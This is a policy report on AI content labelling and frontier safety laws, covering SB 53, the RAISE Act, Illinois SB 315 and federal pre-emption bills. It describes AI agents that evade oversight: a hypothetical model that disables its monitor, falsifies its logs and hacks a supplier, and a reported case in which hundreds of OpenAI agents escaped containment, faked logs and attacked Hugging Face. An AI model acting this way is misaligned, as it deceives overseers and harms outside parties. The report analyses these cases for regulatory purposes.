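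None of these methods can prove that a person made something. *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's plan to watermark text from its Claude models. A detected mark is useful evidence, but a missing one could mean that a person wrote the text, that someone removed the mark or that the text came from a model that never added one. Labels work best with people who don't want to deceive. China bans maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, but the ban helps only if the authorities can find the offenders.

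### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers transparency, separates two duties that China gives largely to the same company. The provider of an AI system must put a machine-readable mark on its output. The *deployer*, an organisation or professional that uses the system, must visibly label deepfakes and certain published text. Providers must also tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

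| | China | EU, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | AI content that might mislead the public | Deepfakes, and text on matters of public interest that no responsible person has reviewed |
| Hidden mark | Metadata required, watermark encouraged | Machine-readable mark required, with no method fixed in the law |
| Private individuals who post AI content | Must declare it | No duty, because personal use doesn't make someone a deployer |
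| Online platforms | Must check metadata and add notices | No duty to check other people's content |

Europe has more ambitious rules for hidden marks but looser ones for what people post. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes a voluntary code that fills in the technical detail. Providers who follow it must combine at least two marking methods, such as signed metadata and a watermark, because no single method currently meets the Act's requirements. Text that can't carry metadata needs only one method, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no watermark. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge. Detecting AI content after someone has stripped its marks is optional, because the available tools aren't good enough.

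The European Commission (2026) announced that about 190 organisations had signed this code by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, which had refused to sign the code on general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own measures are adequate. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is the same as for breaking the duties on general-purpose models.

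The duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus extended the deadline to December 2, 2026 only for the machine-readable mark, and only for generative systems already on the market by August 2. The voluntary code sets a deadline of February 2, 2027 for making watermark detectors work together. Paul, Weiss lists this as a legal deadline, but the Omnibus's transitional rule for Article 50 contains only the December date.

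On July 20, officials approved the content of the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, but the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they become applicable only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. The duties in the Act don't depend on the guidelines' adoption.

### South Korea, Japan, Britain and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output, with clearer labels for realistic fakes. They have further duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and lending. The law also requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The implementing decree sets the compute threshold for this requirement at 10^26 operations, ten times the European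 figure.

The sanctions are much weaker than the duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that neglected its safety duties would face a fine only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. For a company that spends billions on training, this fine matters less than the bad publicity. The Korean approach makes more sense as a way to get many ordinary companies used to labelling than as a way to deter large developers.

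Japan's AI promotion act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no penalties. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it can't fine a company for ignoring the advice, so the act fails the fourth test for a binding rule. Supporters can argue that a country trying to catch up in AI has more to lose from discouraging developers, and that Japan's criminal, copyright and privacy laws already apply to AI. But those laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, and none requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities.

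Britain's new Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had published no bill to do so by the end of 2025. The country's AI Security Institute tests frontier models through agreements with developers and has no statutory power to demand access. Existing British laws do bind AI companies in some situations. For example, Ofcom, the communications regulator, used the Online Safety Act to open its own investigation of X over the Grok images.

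Vietnam has gone further than Britain or Japan. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2025. The law took effect on March 1, 2026, with a longer deadline for systems already in use. Like the EU AI Act, it sorts AI systems by risk and requires labels on some AI-generated content.

### Whether these laws reach severe risks

Most of these laws deal with harm that comes from what people read, see or hear. In an article translated by Geopolitechs, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan presents labelling as a response to deepfakes and false information. Even perfect labelling would not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen or from breaking into a hospital's computers. Korea's duty on very large models is the main exception, but its sanction is the weakest among the binding laws in this section.

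China's filing procedure could miss severe risks. Its tests concentrate on unacceptable answers, so a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. The procedure also covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so it excludes models that a company uses only internally. It probably also excludes models whose weights a company publishes for people abroad to download, since the company would not be offering a service to the mainland public.

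Some scholars see Chinese policy moving towards addressing these risks. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in August 2024 that views on AI safety among China's elite were changing quickly. He pointed to warnings from leading Chinese scientists and to a Communist Party decision that July calling for a system of AI safety oversight. In its technical requirements, SAC/TC260 also tells providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for misuse of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. A government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, also discusses weapons and loss of human control.

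So far, the evidence for this view is stronger on officials' concerns than on companies' obligations. The requirements attach no test or pass mark to the passage on deception and weapons, and the framework is voluntary. Still, China could probably act faster than most countries if its leaders decided to. It already has a filing procedure, a set of required tests and officials who can suspend a service, so adding a test for help with biological weapons would require changing a technical standard. Covering models that never reach the public would require amending the Interim Measures.

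## California, New York and Illinois: published safety plans and incident reports

Three American states have laws aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53. Each law requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents to the state.

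These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws leave deepfakes and biased hiring tools to other legislation. Most duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

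### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company must set its own threshold for dangerous abilities. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

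California can enforce the framework because SB 53's penalty clause covers a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a developer writes that outside testers will check, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. Without such a law, breaking that promise would bring bad publicity and perhaps a complaint about deceptive advertising. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue. The court would decide whether the company did the testing it had promised. It wouldn't have to decide how much testing is enough, a question few judges could answer well.

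Other duties make that comparison easier. With each new model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, it must normally also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

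A company can also change its framework. It must review the document every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The New York and Illinois laws don't require notice before a change takes effect, so a company could in principle drop a safeguard and release a model before publishing the change and its reasons.

### How the three laws differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
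|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
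| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The sums are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but neither clause penalizes it for failing to do so, so that duty fails the fourth test for a binding rule.

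New York's legislature passed a stricter version in 2025, which would have set a substantive standard by prohibiting the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 replaced that text and brought the law closer to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) still goes beyond SB 53 in places. It lets the new office make rules, including rules that require further reports or publications, so New York can extend some duties without another statute. It also requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while the Illinois law requires them to describe only how they approach it.

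New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names the responsible body as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT. A company must give its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration. Unlike a licensing body, the office doesn't approve the model or the framework. The penalty for operating without registering is $1,000 a day.

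A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would enforce registration. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will give the office some technical help. The centre is to evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks.

Illinois was the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed with votes from both parties.

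### One incident and four deadlines

An incident report gives officials facts that a company might otherwise keep to itself, and reports from several companies can reveal a pattern that no single company would see. The first report is short. In New York and Illinois, it needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. The company can amend it later.

The laws require a report only for a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

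- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

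In a hypothetical case, engineers at a large developer discover at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that one of its models misbehaved during routine programming work inside the company. The model, already on sale in America and Europe, switched off the software that monitors it, wrote false entries in its activity log and broke into a supplier's servers. Nobody was hurt, but the engineers conclude that the model could have attacked a power grid in the same way.

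- **New York and Illinois:** the company must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. The 72 hours start once it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, so it can't wait for a full investigation.
- **European Union:** under the Code of Practice, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which gives it until Saturday, March 6. A company that hasn't signed must report "without undue delay".
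- **California:** the company has 15 days from discovery, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, so its report is due on Tuesday, March 16.

If the engineers learned on Tuesday that the model had also interfered with hospital equipment and put patients in immediate danger, all three states would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

In this case, the three states require a report because of the model's deception, whereas the EU requires one because of the break-in. A break-in that injured nobody would not be enough by itself in the three states. A company whose model attacked another firm's computers without hiding anything from its developer might therefore have to report the attack in the EU but not in California.

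Most of what the states receive stays private. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, although officials may share them with other parts of government. California is to publish anonymised summaries every year from January 1, 2027, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Officials can't see what happens inside a company, so they depend heavily on its staff to tell them. Many states already protect employees who report a breach of the law, but this helps less in AI, where a dangerous practice may be legal. The California and Illinois laws therefore also protect covered employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

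Large developers in both states must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who made a report on the investigation. Illinois requires these updates every month. It also requires companies to share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter, except those that accuse them personally.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the invented case, a member of the safety team would qualify, but a database engineer who noticed the false log entries probably would not. The Illinois law protects disclosures to state and federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but not to journalists. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had restricted who qualifies and weakened safeguards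 that critics had sought.

Remedies for retaliation are limited too. A Californian employee can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that the new law offers only injunctions and lawyers' fees. That is a weak remedy for someone who has lost a highly paid job. Illinois's penalty clause doesn't mention retaliation, so an employee there would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so general labour law applies.

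### The first year of SB 53

Few companies routinely reported incidents before SB 53 took effect. Rishi Bommasani, whose group at Stanford University tracks AI transparency, told CalMatters (2025) that only three of the 13 companies the group had recently studied did so, and that the companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year.

The law's first big test was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September that about 1,200 of the agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their activity logs. But at a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later added that the law was not meant to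 require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

That conclusion is defensible but not obvious. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out two of the four forms of critical incident, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. The deception clause is harder to dismiss. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but the agents were taking a hacking test, so the exclusion may not apply. The question would then be whether their conduct showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Their goal of getting the test answers was fairly trivial, but hundreds of agents escaping containment, falsifying records and attacking another company together seems close to what the legislature had in mind.

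The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities earlier, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the earlier one, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits.

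Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to establish whether the company follows it. The public can't use companies' reports to the state to find out, because those reports are confidential.

California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the OpenAI hack. His office is also expanding its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. If Snow is right, OpenAI did not break the law by failing to report. Bonta could still have a case if the company departed from its own framework or misled the public about its safety practices.

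*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, is the most detailed guide to carrying out the law. It regards SB 53 as a critical first step, but says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that automates AI research. One of the paper's co-authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

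### What compliance costs

Opponents of SB 53 object to its cost as well as its gaps. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of heavy compliance burdens and says detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, describe a growing patchwork of state laws. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts would add to this patchwork, which is a main argument for federal legislation to override state laws.

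The existing laws reduce these costs considerably. The revenue threshold spares small companies most of the duties, and redactions can protect sensitive details. The definitions are so similar that a developer could write one framework for all three states and file every incident report within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, advises that developers already prepared for California and New York will need no significant new resources to comply in Illinois for more than a year. The audits could require more from 2028, because few firms have both auditing experience and expertise in frontier models.

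Some advocates of light regulation accept the basic design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Whether a weak plan satisfies the law

A company that promises only to "consider" outside testing where "appropriate" can easily comply, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach. Since companies can be penalized for breaking their frameworks, one that commits to more testing takes on more legal risk than a rival that commits to less, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove precise promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips and the attorney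 general's suspicions.

Publishing safety plans puts some pressure on companies. Customers, journalists and legislators can compare the plans, and a company whose plan is much vaguer than its competitors' may have to explain why. But this pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and those are probably not the companies that most need a law.

The main argument for this design is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed standards. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose their methods and report what goes wrong, so that legislators can base stricter rules on experience.

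This works only if the evidence reaches the state. In 2026 the most useful evidence came from voluntary disclosures, because the law defined a critical safety incident too narrowly to require a report. This has strengthened the case for revising the law. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, now supports a stronger SB 53, and Californian legislators introduced further bills in December. One fairly simple amendment would make a model's unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers reportable even when nobody is hurt.

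## Why the United States has no federal statute: the bills and the dispute over state law

California could lose the power to make that amendment. Since 2025, Congress has argued over whether to replace state AI laws with a federal one, but has passed neither a replacement nor a ban on state laws. In early December 2026, no federal statute required the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for dangerous abilities, write a safety plan, report an incident or get approval before release.

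General federal laws on fraud, hacking and consumer protection apply to AI companies, and Congress has also legislated on particular uses of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can get early access to new models, but only if developers agree. But Congress hasn't placed any safety duty on the companies that build the models.

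### Floors, ceilings and bans

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is known as pre-emption. Congress can also specify in a statute which state laws it displaces, so the extent of pre-emption is largely a political choice.

A federal *floor* is a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage. A federal *ceiling* stops states from going further than federal law. For example, a state can't require packaged food to carry a nutrition label that differs from the federal one. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to publish a safety framework and nothing else. Illinois could keep its annual audit if that law were a floor, but would lose it if the law were a ceiling, and no federal audit would replace it.

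The first major attempt to pre-empt state AI laws would have imposed no federal duties. In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation to a budget bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to adopt. Republicans later offered to shorten the ban to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were promoting similar language again that November.

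### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving federal broadband money not meant for building networks.

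An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and the second argument is weak while no federal statute covers frontier safety. One constitutional argument is that a state law burdens commerce in other states too heavily. That argument became harder to win after 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that applied to pork from other states.

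The other main argument is that a state violates free speech when it forces a company to publish something. This is a more serious threat to laws such as SB 53 because they depend on publication. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other content. California could reply that a safety framework describes a product's dangers and how its maker controls them, which is closer to a chemical company's safety disclosures than to an opinion about speech.

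No court appears to have struck down any of the three frontier laws. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York opened registration under its law 11 months after the order. The order may have discouraged some states from legislating, but Illinois passed its frontier law, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group.

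In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A federal statute setting that standard would displace state law, which the president's order could not do.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its frontier safety part copies much of the three state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury was imminent.

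The draft would also strengthen several of those duties. Large developers would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI to assess both whether the framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a breach of federal AI law could get their jobs back, with double back pay. An incident could be reportable even if nobody was hurt, although the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft omits the states' clause on models that deceive their developers.

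In return, Congress would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors expected to displace the three frontier laws, California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, and part of California's law on watermarks.

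The distinction between development and use is hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of chatbot laws. A rule about how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive. But if a state required the company to train or test the chatbot differently before release, a court could treat that as regulating development. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling".

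### The FRONTIER Act and its November revision

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These requirements would directly address the problem of undemanding plans under the state laws.

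The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) increase with a company's size. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Large developers would also need a framework and an annual audit of whether they follow it. The largest would have to keep a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. The bill's definition of an incident includes "loss of control of such model", even if no one is injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

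The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored one duty for a year could owe $365 million. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be just under 2% of revenue, much closer to the European maximum of 3% than to California's single $1 million penalty. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for defying the order.

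The July version would displace fewer state laws than the draft would have, but with no time limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the three state frontier laws as the target. California might argue from the word "new" that its existing duties survive, but the bill also forbids states to enforce such laws, and a judge would probably give weight to the sponsors' stated purpose.

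State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and sue for federal penalties. California would lose its power to write frontier safety rules but keep some power to enforce the federal ones. The bill also preserves state laws on children's safety and on the use of AI. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan said this narrower approach had persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group, to support the bill.

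The bill has two gaps that matter more because it pre-empts state law on three subjects. First, it gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their first federal framework but doesn't delay pre-emption, so a developer could spend up to a year without an enforceable framework under either state or federal law. Second, it drops the earlier protection for whistleblowers, an omission that ARI criticised in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. As *Congress moves at tech pace* observes, an employee could report an incident through the bill's public channel and then lose their job for it. California's and Illinois's protections would probably survive, because retaliation isn't one of the three pre-empted subjects, but employees elsewhere would gain no protection from the bill.

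On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", which would let states keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one. This would also close the one-year gap, provided that state duties stayed in force until the federal ones began. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so the revision's effect on particular state laws is still uncertain.

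### A Senate duty of care, and two stricter bills

Senate negotiators took a different approach in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

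A duty of care is broader than a duty to follow one's own plan, because a company that kept every promise in a weak framework could still break the law by failing to take reasonable precautions. But "reasonable" has little settled meaning in a field this new. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. Klobuchar insisted that government experts help test the models, and the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. They had not published any text when Stan wrote four days later.

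On the day Trahan's revision came out, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

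By December 4, the outline had become a discussion draft and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Schiff's bill goes furthest because it would create a licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

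| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcement | Sanction | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Framework, incident reports, licensed auditor | CAISI; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day | Displaced for three years if they regulate model development |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Framework that meets federal minimums, audits, incident reports | New Under Secretary; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Displaced on three frontier safety subjects |
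| FRONTIER Act (November summary) | Similar structure, full text awaited | New Commerce regulator | Full text awaited | Kept |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Duty of care | Federal government, with details under negotiation | Blocked release | Displaced |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December) | Framework, incident reports, outside checks | New Commerce regulator | Civil penalties and emergency orders | Kept |
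| MONITOR Act (December) | Approval before release | New Commerce regulator | Blocked release | Kept |

AI companies have also written proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same week as the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

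### Where the bills stand after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, with a few undecided, and 55 Senate seats to 44. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, bills the current one hasn't passed will have lapsed, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

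None of the proposals was close to passing before the election. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August break, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. He and Thune will lose their leadership posts to Democrats in January, so their version, which would override state law, has probably lost its best chance of passing.

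Democrats will still need Republican votes. By WilmerHale's figures, they are five short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House. What Trump would veto is hard to predict. He asked for minimal burdens in his March framework, but Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to new models.

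A Democratic majority also won't necessarily put catastrophic risk first. WilmerHale names job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI issues candidates campaigned on. These are easier to explain to voters than a licensing system for auditors, and they could take up much of the time Congress has for AI.

### The case for waiting, and the replies

Opponents of early rules argue that nobody yet knows how to measure the risks a statute would regulate. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. No accepted method exists for estimating the chance that a model will help kill more than 50 people, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

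As in the debate over SB 53, this argument is stronger against detailed standards than against incident reports. The FRONTIER Act also leaves the content of frameworks to regulations that the Under Secretary must review every year, so an official could correct a bad requirement without waiting for Congress. But this flexibility also gives a political appointee considerable power over a few very valuable companies.

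The industry has quantified its objection that state AI laws are costly. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that displacing these laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. He attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

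The estimate also has little bearing on the frontier bills. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only three states have passed frontier safety laws, so displacing those would produce a small part of any savings. The burden on small companies also comes mostly from other kinds of AI law, such as rules for hiring software, which apply to ordinary businesses. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company needs a framework only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. Small companies could still be hurt indirectly if the developers whose models they use raised prices or stopped publishing weights.

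Politicians on both sides of the argument want the United States to stay ahead of China. Opponents of early rules fear that such rules would slow American companies while Chinese competitors caught up. Because China's generative AI rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, an American law on internal use could impose a burden that Chinese competitors don't have. How much this matters depends on the duty. Writing a framework and paying for an audit should cost a leading developer little compared with the billions it spends on training, but it could lose its lead over competitors if it had to wait months for a licence.

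Some opponents say that existing law is enough, since a company whose model hacks a hospital can already be sued and perhaps prosecuted. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it mostly applies after the damage, and only if someone learns what happened. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, made this last point when she introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

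People who want stricter rules also have reason to be wary of an early statute. Congress rarely revisits a subject quickly, so a weak law could remain in place for years, and if it set a ceiling on state rules, states could not add stricter ones. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that displacing state laws would be risky if the courts might later strike down the federal law that replaced them.

### Which government should decide

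Much of this dispute would continue even if everyone agreed on what developers should do. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act wanted fairly demanding duties and a federal ceiling on state rules. CCIA also wants one national standard, but a lighter one. ARI wants demanding duties and a federal floor. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to let the government, rather than companies, set binding standards and to leave states free to add to them.

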